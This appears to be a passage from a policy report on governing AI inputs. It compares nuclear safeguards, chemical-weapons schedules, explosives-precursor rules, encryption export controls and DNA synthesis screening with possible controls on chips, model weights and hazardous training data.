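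Next, the laboratory looks for a reason to publish openly. One reason would be an outbreak caused by this virus, because health agencies would need the measurements quickly. Another would be that equivalent data is already public, since a restriction would then protect very little. If neither applies, the laboratory should not publish the full dataset, because it could not undo publication.

Registered access can mean letting approved users download a copy of the data or requiring them to work with it in a secure environment. If 200 users download copies and each has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking or losing theirs in a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Checking identities reduces the risk from each user, but every download creates another copy to protect. A secure environment avoids this because users never hold a copy.

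For BDL-3 data, the laboratory should therefore choose registered access in a secure environment and approve each project separately. It can publish a general description of the dataset, so that other scientists know it exists, along with any findings that a biosecurity reviewer has cleared. Until a suitable environment is available, it should keep the data closed and run approved analyses itself for outside researchers.

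BDL-4 data should start closed. The laboratory could later admit a few screened teams whose work needs those variants, for instance to test whether a vaccine still protects against them. It should not let the teams take out the weights of models trained on the data. Someone with a dangerous design would still have to make the virus. Checks on DNA orders might stop them, but the laboratory cannot count on every supplier to make those checks.

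The laboratory should name the person who can change the access level and should review that level regularly, perhaps once a year. It can loosen the restrictions if tests show that such data adds little to what models can do. It also needs an emergency procedure for releasing the data to health agencies within hours if the virus starts to spread.

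## Applying the methods of nuclear safeguards to computing power

A rule on chips, weights or data binds only the countries that adopt it. If several governments agreed to limit the most powerful AI systems, each would want to know that the others were complying. The most developed system for checking such agreements covers nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organisation linked to the United Nations, inspects nuclear plants to check that governments are not diverting material from them to weapons. It calls its methods safeguards, and several researchers have asked whether they would also work for computing power.

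### How nuclear safeguards work

Most countries accept safeguards under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Members other than the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) give up nuclear weapons and place all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities under safeguards. The five powers instead offer the IAEA a list of facilities, and it picks some of them to inspect.

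According to the IAEA's Safeguards Glossary, inspectors try to detect the removal of material from declared plants, secret production at those plants, and material or plants that the government never declared. Their work starts with the government's declaration, which describes each plant and how material flows through it. Full safeguards begin once uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, so they do not cover uranium ore.

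Inspectors then use material accountancy, which resembles a shop's stock-take. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, explains that each plant submits an itemised list giving the type, form, quantity and location of its material. For each area of the plant, the IAEA calculates:

unaccounted material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

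The difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material is rarely zero, because nobody can measure liquids and powders perfectly. If a plant handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1%, the error is 80 kilograms. Inspectors have to judge whether measurement error can explain the difference.

IAEA inspectors cannot watch every site continuously, so they put tamper-evident seals on containers and leave cameras in storage halls. If a seal is intact, they don't have to measure the contents again. During a visit they compare records, count items and test samples. They also look for signs of hidden activity. Afina and Lewis (2023) point out in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that plutonium and highly enriched uranium leave distinctive traces that routine inspections can detect even in tiny amounts. The IAEA expects some operators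 to cheat by falsifying records, substituting dummy fuel or borrowing material from another plant on the day of a visit.

How often inspectors visit depends largely on the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material at which the IAEA cannot rule out that one explosive device could be made. It also depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into weapon parts.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal weapon parts | Usual goal for detecting a diversion |
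|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days from metal, 1 to 3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days from metal, 1 to 3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA (2025) reminded Iran of the one-month inspection goal for highly enriched uranium in a letter that July. A state that already had the uranium metal and a tested design could finish its weapon parts well within a month, so even a timely inspection might come too late to stop it.

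Countries that export nuclear goods add their own controls. The Zangger Committee, an informal group of exporters, keeps a "trigger list" of equipment and material that its members sell to countries without nuclear weapons only if the IAEA can safeguard the nuclear material involved. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has a similar list and another for dual-use goods. It also limits resale and expects buyers to protect the material physically. National governments are responsible for fences, guards and other physical protection.

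Safeguards are cheap by the standards of the AI industry. The IAEA's *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots €171.4 million to nuclear verification in 2026, or 39% of the agency's operational regular budget, and the same amount in 2027. In 2024 the agency carried out over 3,000 verification activities in the field, at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Dividing the 2026 allotment by the 2024 count gives roughly €57,000 per activity, including laboratories and office work. But member states have frozen the budget while the amount of material under safeguards has reached a record. Some also pay late. In a statement on the agency's 2025 accounts, the EU complained that €124.2 million of that year's contributions, nearly a third, was still outstanding.

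### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Until the early 1990s, IAEA inspectors mostly checked what governments had declared. Iraq exploited this in the 1980s by running a secret enrichment programme while inspectors checked its declared material. They discovered the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

In 1993 the IAEA began looking for ways to check that declarations were complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to the model Additional Protocol, a further, voluntary agreement under which a state reports on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, and lets inspectors visit more places. Of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements in 2024, 137 also had an Additional Protocol in force, Nuclear Engineering International reports. The IAEA was confident that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of those 137. For 61 others, it could confirm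 this only for the declared material.

Enforcement failed in North Korea even though detection worked. In 1992 the IAEA's samples suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. North Korea refused a special inspection, expelled the inspectors in 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006.

Afina and Lewis (2023) counted Iran among the countries where safeguards had so far helped to prevent proliferation. The IAEA can no longer confirm this. It lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after Israeli and American strikes in June 2025. In February 2026, Iran told the agency by letter that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (quoted in IAEA, 2026). The agency's board has since referred the case to the UN Security Council, according to Jornal do Comércio's *AIEA perde visibilidade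 sobre programa nuclear do Irã e não vê inspeções* (2026).

RTTNews' *IAEA Calls For Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reports that Iran had declared 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. If all of it was enriched to 60%, Iran's highest declared level, it contained about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. In November 2026 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, could not say where Iran's nuclear material was or what had happened to it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي*. By then inspectors had access only to the Bushehr power station. Grossi had told the Security Council in October that satellites were no substitute for access on the ground.

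Like nuclear safeguards, an agreement on computing power would depend on governments consenting to inspections. A government could close its data centres to inspectors during a crisis, when the other parties would most want to know what was happening inside.

Unlike lost uranium, which stays just as dangerous for decades, lost chips become a smaller share of the world's computing power over time. The world's stock of computing power has recently doubled about every nine months, so chips that disappeared 18 months ago now make up about a quarter of their original share. However, better methods let their new owner do more with the same chips.

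### A significant quantity of computing power

To plan inspections of data centres, an agency would need to decide how many missing chips matter. One option is the number that could train a model large enough to worry governments within a set time. A total of 10²⁶ FLOP is a reasonable starting point, since it appears in California's law and in China's draft export rules. With H100s running at 40% of their peak speed for 90 days, the number is:

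10²⁶ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 32,500 chips

At the H100's release price, a unit of 32,500 chips costs about $1.1 billion. The largest known data centre has the equivalent of 46 units. Epoch AI estimates that between 294,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. That is 9 to 49 units, with a central estimate of about 20.

The IAEA plans its inspections to detect the loss of a single significant quantity of nuclear material. By that standard, an agency for chips would begin with a very large gap in its accounts, because the smuggled chips amount to 20 equivalent units. But these chips are probably spread among many owners. In hundreds of small clusters, they could not easily train 20 large models, although they could run many copies of existing ones.

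The compute unit is much less fixed than the eight kilograms of plutonium used in nuclear safeguards, because it changes with the chip model, the time allowed and the methods developers use.

| Assumption | Chips in one unit |
|---|---|
| H100s for 90 days | 32,500 |
| H100s for 30 days | 97,500 |
| H100s for a year | 8,000 |
| B200s for 90 days | 14,300 |
| H100s for 90 days, after one year of threefold efficiency gains | 10,800 |
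| H100s for 90 days, after three years of threefold gains | 1,200 |
| H100s for 90 days, after one year of tenfold gains | 3,250 |

The last three rows keep the model's capability constant and let the FLOP total fall. An agency concerned only with the most advanced models would instead raise the total, because the largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year. One year of such growth would raise the number of chips from 32,500 to 162,500. Before choosing a number, negotiators would therefore have to decide whether the agreement was about a dangerous capability or about the most advanced models.

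Revising the number of missing chips that inspectors are expected to detect would also change their workload. At a site with 100,000 chips, an inspector who checks eight at random has a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 32,500. If the number is lowered to 1,200, the inspector must check about 250 to have the same chance.

A state that diverts plutonium needs a certain mass of it, however long it waits, but it can make up for having fewer chips by running them for longer. Chip-days would therefore be a better measure for an agreement. Performing 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 2.9 million H100-days. If inspectors came once a year, they would have to be able to detect 8,000 missing chips. If they came every 30 days, they could concentrate on losses of 97,500 or more, provided they also watched for small losses that persisted from one visit to the next. The IAEA has a similar concern about "protracted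 diversion", in which a state removes a little material at a time.

A given quantity of plutonium also goes into only one weapon, whereas the same chips can complete four 90-day training runs a year. A unit based on the chips needed for training also doesn't measure the capacity to use finished models. A stolen model with a trillion weights can run on 13 H100s, which is 1/2,500 of the unit.

### Which methods work for chips

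Declarations would be simple to design. An operator could state each site's location, power supply, owner and number of chips. Governments would have to require these declarations by law, because companies own most AI chips. As with uranium, the duty to report could start after the raw-material stage. For chips, it could start at the plant that packages the processor with its memory, because few such plants exist and each finished chip can have its own identifier.

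Deciding who has to declare their computing power would be harder. Nuclear safeguards are weakest in the five recognised nuclear powers, which choose the facilities they offer for inspection. If an AI agreement made the same exception for the leading powers, it would miss most of the world's computing power, which is in the United States and, to a much smaller extent, China. An effective agreement would have to bind those two countries more tightly than nuclear safeguards ever have.

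Accountancy should work better for chips than for plutonium, because chips are separate items that an inspector can count exactly. Suppose a site starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000, ships 5,000 and scraps 1,000. It should end with 114,000. If it has 112,500, 1,500 chips are missing, and measurement error can't explain the difference.

An operator could hide a diversion by reporting the missing chips as scrapped. If a site with 650,000 chips reports that 5% failed during the year, it has written off a full unit of 32,500. The IAEA stops safeguarding nuclear material only when someone has used it up, diluted it or otherwise made it practically impossible to recover. A chip agency would need similar proof, which it could get by having inspectors watch the operator destroy the failed chips.

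Accountancy cannot reveal a forbidden training run on chips that never leave the building. The closest nuclear parallel is the misuse of a declared plant, such as when an operator secretly puts uranium into a safeguarded reactor to make plutonium. Inspectors can look for the uranium or for traces of the plutonium. But a training run leaves no residue on the chips, so an inspector who arrives a week later has to rely on the operator's logs.

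Continuous monitoring could help auditors detect unreported training runs. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip does not answer in time, it may be busy with an unreported run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, which protects the operator's secrets. But most chips in a commercial data centre are busy with lawful work, so the check is most useful for chips that the operator has declared idle. For the rest, the auditor would need usage reports and a way to confirm them.

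Seals and cameras have narrower uses. Seals suit chips in storage or transit, but technicians would break them when opening working servers for repairs. An agency could also seal the network connections between groups of chips to show that nobody had joined them into a larger cluster. A camera at a loading bay can record servers leaving. Neither device can show what software the chips are running.

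Wider access, like that granted by the Additional Protocol, would help inspectors find undeclared sites. A cluster of 32,500 H100s needs about 65 megawatts, including cooling, so inspectors could ask to visit buildings that use that much electricity without an obvious reason. But an operator could spread the same chips over 65 sites of one megawatt each. Inspectors would therefore also want access to chip factories and memory makers, whose output should match the number of registered chips. If the factories had made 100,000 more chips than were registered, the agency would know that some were missing, even if it didn't yet know where to look.

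Supplier rules fit chips well. Governments could agree that their companies will sell advanced chips only to buyers that accept location checks and inspections. The United States already sets some conditions on its own, but a suppliers' group would also need Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. The group would have less influence over China as China makes more of its own chips.

Physical protection matters less for chips than for plutonium. A thief could carry a significant quantity of plutonium in a bag, but 32,500 chips fill more than 4,000 servers.

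### Proposals for an international system

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, which would grow out of the network of government AI safety institutes. It would start by testing advanced models, then develop safeguards, monitor compliance and try out inspections of data centres. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would begin with a register of advanced chips, each with a unique identity. It would then add random audits and records of every transfer, and later security features inside the chips. A country could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified that country's rules on frontier AI.

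Krawec assesses 24 of the IAEA's tools one by one, without arguing for or against a new agency. The assessment rates each tool's feasibility by how complex it is, how much international cooperation it needs, who would support it and how soon it could start. Krawec rates a public database of open information highly feasible, voluntary reports by developers moderately feasible and compulsory lists of data-centre hardware hardly feasible at present.

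| Proposal | What it could establish | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Public database | Announced models, known data centres, shipments and discrepancies between them | Funding and analysts; nobody's consent |
| Voluntary reports | What a developer chooses to disclose about its computing power, tests and incidents | Willing developers and an agreed format |
| Chip register | How many chips exist and who should have each one | Chip makers in every producing country, including China, and a duty to report resales |
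| Data-centre declarations | What each operator says it has | National laws and a trusted body to keep the reports confidential |
| Inspections | Whether the chips are there | Consent from the host government and operator, with access at short notice |
| Continuous usage checks | Whether chips are doing more than the operator reported | Secure hardware, outside testing and a permanent connection |

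The IAEA's database shows how the first of these could work. Software searches for news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts about nuclear technology, and adds new items to the database twice a day. It labels each item by country, facility and stage of the fuel cycle, and an AI program predicts its relevance. Analysts then correct the results, which can take as little as five minutes a day. Epoch AI already collects some similar information on chips and data centres.

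This proposal is the easiest because it requires nothing from governments or companies, but for the same reason it cannot uncover much of what they want to hide. Krawec argues that the IAEA works because it compares what states report, what inspectors find and what other sources show. This kind of comparison revealed the unexplained gap at Megaspeed.

Voluntary reporting also has a nuclear precedent. In 1999 the IAEA's board was concerned about neptunium, which lay outside ordinary safeguards but posed some risk of proliferation. The agency wrote to 39 states to ask about their stocks and exports of neptunium and a related metal, americium, rather than renegotiate the safeguards agreements. An AI agency could likewise request voluntary reports on new types of chip while its members debated whether to add them to the formal rules.

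Inspections would probably be affordable, though persuading governments to accept them would be harder than paying for them. At the IAEA's rough cost of €57,000 per activity, monthly visits to the 140 or so data centres that exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023 would cost about €96 million a year. There are more sites now, and technical monitoring would cost extra, but the total would still be small compared with the price of the chips.

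History suggests that the terms of an agreement on computing power would matter. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear policy, several of which examine the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal for an international body to control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. According to one of the works, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

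Belfield's proposals could meet the same objection. They reward participation with access to chips, most of which American companies design. This gives countries with no chip industry a strong incentive to join, but the incentive is weaker for China, which is building its own industry and has reason to fear that the United States could cut off supplies again. *Chips for Peace*, a 2024 proposal that Hatz also reviews, would also offer participating countries a broad share of AI's benefits. Even so, a club of countries with advanced technology could deepen global inequality, and critics have said the same of the nuclear system.

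### The dispute over the comparison

Many critics think nuclear policy is the wrong model altogether. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 essay by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn in AI Frontiers, gives three reasons.

AI has uses in almost every industry, whereas nuclear power provides less than 10% of the world's energy and nuclear technology's most important geopolitical use is in weapons. Restrictions on AI are therefore likely to hinder harmless activity much more than nuclear restrictions do.

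AI also has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium, which every nuclear weapon requires. Horowitz and Kahn consider chips the closest match, but smugglers have already moved many of them. The few companies that dominate the chip supply chain may not dominate it for long. If open models are good enough for most military and criminal purposes, governments will have less need to collect restricted chips. Afina and Lewis add that AI would be very difficult to contain because it is mainly software.

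Even an old and crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of an AI system rises gradually with its performance. Nuclear safeguards rely on a line between having a weapon and not having one, and there is no obvious equivalent for AI. Horowitz and Kahn accept that a system far more capable than any human might create such a line, but they consider this unproven.

Belfield's main reply is that the supply chain for AI chips is more concentrated. Each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. By this measure, chips should be easier to control at the source than much nuclear equipment. But the comparison leaves out buyers, and far more organisations own AI chips than own enrichment equipment. Belfield concedes that the case would be much weaker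 if larger training runs stopped producing better models, if developers found much more efficient methods, or if they could easily spread training over many sites.

Supporters can also point out that nuclear limits are partly the result of negotiation. An advisory group suggested the IAEA's quantities and detection times in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The quantities are still in use. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Energy Department uses four kilograms of plutonium where the IAEA uses eight, because they make different assumptions about who might build the weapon. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, so any change becomes a political dispute over funding.

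This reply is right that an imperfect number can support a working system. But physics limits the disagreement over plutonium to about a factor of two, and the IAEA has been able to keep the same figure for decades. A compute agency might have to cut its figure by two thirds every year, and each cut would require more inspections and a larger budget. The IAEA's members have been reluctant to pay even for a system that needs no such revisions.

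Hatz thinks the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It gives researchers a vocabulary for describing rivalry between states, shows which policies have failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Learning that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful. The critics' arguments are stronger against copying the whole nuclear system than against borrowing a particular method, such as a register of numbered items.

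Horowitz and Kahn prefer to learn from bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Afina and Lewis suggest approvals like those for new medicines, and an expert panel like the one on climate change. These would help governments judge whether AI products are safe, but they would not help one government find out whether another was secretly training a model that both had agreed not to build. If countries never make such an agreement, they will have little use for inspectors.

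### Applying the methods to weights

The critics' strongest argument is that models are easy to copy. An inventory can reveal the theft of eight kilograms of plutonium because the plant has eight kilograms less. Copying a file of weights leaves the original unchanged, so the accounts still balance. Swabs, item counts and visits to suspicious buildings are no better at finding a copy on a hidden drive.

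Declaring a model would still have some value. A developer could report that the model exists, how much computing power it took to train and which servers hold it. An inspector could then check that a server held the declared model by comparing the file's cryptographic fingerprint with the registered one, without reading the weights. This would confirm that the declared copies were in place, but it would not rule out undeclared copies.

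Physical protection suits closed weights best, because its purpose is to prevent the first theft. RAND's higher security levels already require isolated areas and approval by more than one person, as nuclear practice does. None of these methods applies once a developer publishes a model.

| Nuclear method | Chips | Closed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Yes, if the leading powers also take part | Partly: known copies only |
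| Material accountancy | Yes, more exactly than for plutonium | No |
| Seals and cameras | In storage and at exits | Partly: they can show tampering with a server |
| Inspection of declared sites | Yes for location, poorly for use | Only to confirm a declared copy |
| Traces of past activity | No | No |
| Access to undeclared sites | For large clusters | No |
| Supplier rules | Yes, while few countries make advanced chips | Only where the developer chooses who receives a copy |
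| Physical protection | Of limited importance | Yes |
| A fixed significant quantity | Only with frequent revision | No, since one copy is enough |

In 1992 the IAEA used samples to uncover plutonium work that North Korea had already finished. But inspectors could not reliably reconstruct a past AI training run from the chips or the weights, so governments would have to agree on monitoring and install it before the training they wanted to prevent began.

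## Lessons from controls on chemicals, encryption and synthetic DNA

Governments have tried to control goods that were common from the start, including industrial chemicals, encryption software and made-to-order DNA. Nuclear safeguards, by contrast, deal with materials that few organisations possess. Like AI inputs, these common goods have far more lawful users than dangerous ones. The parallels with AI are mostly inferred, because the people who designed these controls usually had other dangers in mind.

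### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and opens the chemical industry to international inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Inspectors cannot treat every ingredient of a weapon as contraband, because many have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol is used to make inks as well as mustard gas, and phosgene, a weapon in the First World War, is a raw material for plastics.

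The treaty therefore sorts chemicals into three schedules, based roughly on their commercial use and their relevance to warfare. According to the *Introduction* from NACWC, India's national authority for the convention, Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons and their close relatives. A country may keep no more than one tonne of these, for research, medical or protective purposes. For other chemicals, companies report to their government above one threshold, and the OPCW may inspect above a second, usually higher one. NACWC's *Thresholds* lists the inspection figures.

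| Category | Example | Yearly amount that a plant must declare | Yearly amount that allows inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2A* | BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Rest of Schedule 2A | Amiton, a nerve agent first sold as a pesticide | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2B | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Many industrial products | 30 or 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

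Plants in the last row make no scheduled chemicals. The UK government's *OPCW inspection guidance* (2016) says they are included because of their "versatile production capabilities", which means they could switch to making something dangerous. They are the closest chemical parallel to a data centre, where the same chips can run a shopping site or train a model.

Inspectors check that a plant's declaration is accurate and that its work is consistent with the treaty. The OPCW made 241 industry inspections in 2019, when its whole budget was about €70 million. Several thousand plants were subject to inspection, so an ordinary plant might wait a decade or two for a visit.

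The Chemical Weapons Convention has done most to eliminate weapons that governments admitted having. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 70,000 tonnes. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators later found that its government had used sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017. They also blamed Syrian forces for attacks with chlorine, which is not on the convention's lists of controlled chemicals because it is widely needed for water treatment and industry. Using chlorine as a weapon is still illegal, since the convention bans any toxic chemical intended for that purpose.

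The schedules have also been slow to change. According to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022), members first amended the list of chemicals in 2019, when they added one chemical and three chemical families to Schedule 1. The additions included the Novichok nerve agents, which a Russian chemist had revealed in 1992 and attackers used in Salisbury, England, in 2018. A training-compute threshold could lose a tenfold safety margin in one or two years, so a similar delay would make it useless.

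Chemical thresholds measured in tonnes are meant to reveal a military programme, but the Aum Shinrikyo cult used only a few kilograms of impure sarin to kill more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Stopping small groups therefore requires controls on much smaller purchases.

### Explosives precursors

Bomb-makers can use chemicals from ordinary shops, so since 2013 the EU has restricted what the public can buy. Hydrogen peroxide, for example, is a disinfectant and hair bleach, but terrorists used it to make the explosives for attacks in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016 and Manchester in 2017.

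The original rules let countries choose between bans, licences and registration for the restricted chemicals, and the resulting differences hindered trade. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019), which replaced them, states that the earlier controls had "not adequately prevented criminals from acquiring" the chemicals. The Council of the European Union (2019) still judged that those controls had reduced the threat, and European Sources Online reports that the amount on the consumer market had fallen. Both findings can be true because a smaller supply makes the chemicals harder, but not impossible, to buy.

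The stricter rules have applied since February 2021. Anyone may buy hydrogen peroxide at concentrations up to 12%. Between 12% and 35%, members of the public may buy it only with a licence, which not every country offers, and above 35% they may not buy it at all. Businesses and farmers who need the chemical for their work are exempt, but the seller must check their identity, trade and intended use.

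Sellers must also watch for customers who cannot explain what a chemical is for, want unusual amounts or insist on paying large sums in cash. They can refuse the sale, and must report it within 24 hours of deciding it is suspicious. The 2013 rules only required a report "without undue delay". Online marketplaces have the same reporting duty, and each country must run a contact point that is open day and night, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law.

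Sellers bear most of the cost because they have to train staff and keep records. The system's effectiveness is also limited by their judgement, and a patient buyer can collect small amounts from many shops without raising suspicion. Cloud rental has the same weakness.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the Cold War it mainly protected military and diplomatic secrets, and the United States put it on the Munitions List alongside weapons. By the 1990s banks and online shops needed it too, but American companies still required a licence to export strong versions.

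Companies could readily export software with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values. A 128-bit key, available to American users, has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many. In 1995 a French student found the 40-bit key protecting a Netscape message in eight days by trying possible keys on borrowed computers. As computing became cheaper, the exportable software came to offer almost no protection.

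Strong encryption was already available abroad. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program that soon spread over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. His supporters published the source code as a book, because the export rules did not cover printed matter, and volunteers overseas scanned the pages to recreate the program.

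The main legal challenge came from Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley who had devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He wanted to publish a paper, the source code and plain-English instructions. The State Department classified Snuffle as a "defense article" that needed an export licence, and Bernstein sued. A district court ruled in 1996 that source code was speech under the First Amendment and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint (a restriction before publication). President Clinton had meanwhile moved civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, but Commerce still required licences.

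The Ninth Circuit appeals court sided with Bernstein in May 1999. It objected that officials had unlimited discretion and that applicants had no assurance of a prompt decision or review by a judge, according to LexPlug's *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*. The court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government changed the rules before the new hearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

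Under the rules of January 2000, companies could export most retail encryption after a single technical review. Anyone could post public source code online if they sent the government a copy or the web address. The old limits were still doing damage in 2015, when researchers found that attackers could force many websites to fall back on the weak "export" encryption left in their software.

Export controls probably delayed strong encryption in ordinary products for several years, which may have helped intelligence agencies, but they did not keep it from anyone determined to have it. Model weights resemble encryption code once a developer publishes them. Anyone can copy the file, a government cannot enforce its restrictions on users abroad, and the restrictions mainly burden companies that obey the law. Several countries also produce good open models, as several produced good encryption.

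The resemblance is much weaker before publication. A competent programmer could rebuild Snuffle from Bernstein's paper with an ordinary computer, but rebuilding a frontier model from a description takes thousands of costly chips. Governments can therefore influence who makes such models, which they never could with encryption. Encryption also mostly protects its users, and the government objected because it could no longer read their messages, whereas a capable model can protect a network or help someone attack it.

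It is unclear whether American courts would treat publishing weights as speech. The Ninth Circuit's withdrawn opinion is not binding, and the court stressed that not all software is expression, according to Global Freedom of Expression's *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999). Programmers read source code to learn how something works, but people cannot read the billions of numbers in a model's weights that way. A government that wanted to license the release of weights would still be wise to avoid the faults the court found, for example by publishing a capability limit, deciding applications within a fixed time and allowing appeals to a judge.

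### Synthetic DNA

Laboratories order DNA by sending a sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it. In 2002 scientists built poliovirus from chemicals, and companies began looking for ways to keep synthetic DNA from people who might misuse it (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). In the usual check, software compares the order with known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

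Screening of synthetic DNA orders was voluntary for years. Gammack, who heads a DNA company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning customers away, so a firm that skips it may win the business. Companies that already screen would gain from a rule binding their competitors, but the incentive to skip screening is real. If firms with 80% of the market screen, a careless customer has an 80% chance of being screened, but a determined one needs to find only one firm in the other 20%.

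Even firms that screen can miss dangerous orders. In an FBI-approved test, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 providers, and 36 sent them. In October 2025 researchers reported that some proteins redesigned by AI could get past screening software in computer tests. Screening companies had issued fixes before the study came out, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, but someone has to pay for such updates indefinitely.

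The United States moved from voluntary guidance to a condition of research funding in 2024, and replaced that framework with a stricter one on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. Scientists with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must:

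- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
- verify customers and report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

New benchtop DNA synthesisers must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. Scientists who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

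The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, so a supplier that serves only them has little reason to start screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays further doubts from specialists interviewed by *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries about orders below the 50-nucleotide limit. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy leaves out benchtop machines already in use, and that scientists can alter DNA without ordering it. NIST has a lot to do quickly and no guaranteed funding.

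Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would go further. The Senate bill would cover every provider selling to American customers and add audits and simulated attacks, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. Neither bill had passed by 12 November 2026, and NTI was already aiming for a combined bill in the next Congress.

The European Commission proposed its own screening rules in December 2025 as part of the *European Biotech Act* (2025). It argued that different or missing national rules raise costs, put responsible companies at a disadvantage and weaken prevention. The plan covers benchtop DNA synthesis machines and would create an advisory group to monitor new risks, including biological AI models, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. It was still a proposal when an Austrian parliamentary committee debated it on 7 October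 2026, according to OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026). Britain issued voluntary guidance in October 2024, which may have become binding since. Hopkins's *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

### Choices that carry over to AI inputs

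Several design choices recur in these regimes. The matches with AI inputs in the table are inferences from how each regime worked.

| Design choice | Where governments used it | AI input it suits best | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A low threshold for declaring and a higher one for inspecting | Chemical weapons | Chips and rented computing power | Better methods reduce the amount that matters |
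| Sellers report suspicious orders | Explosives precursors, DNA | Rented computing power and paid access to models | Customers use many sellers or false names |
| Ordinary use is exempt | Weak hydrogen peroxide, retail encryption | Consumer chips and most data | Users disguise or divide dangerous work |
| A few intermediaries do the checking | DNA | Chips, cloud services and new hazardous data | One careless firm is enough |
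| The machine refuses unauthorised jobs | Benchtop DNA machines | Chips with built-in licences | Older machines remain in use |

A second, lower threshold would make it harder to evade the US rental rule by splitting an order between unconnected providers. If providers had to declare any restricted customer renting more than about 76 H100s, a tenth of the licensing limit, the declarations would include every rental kept just under that limit. They would reveal a split order only if one office received them all and could link the different names the customer used.

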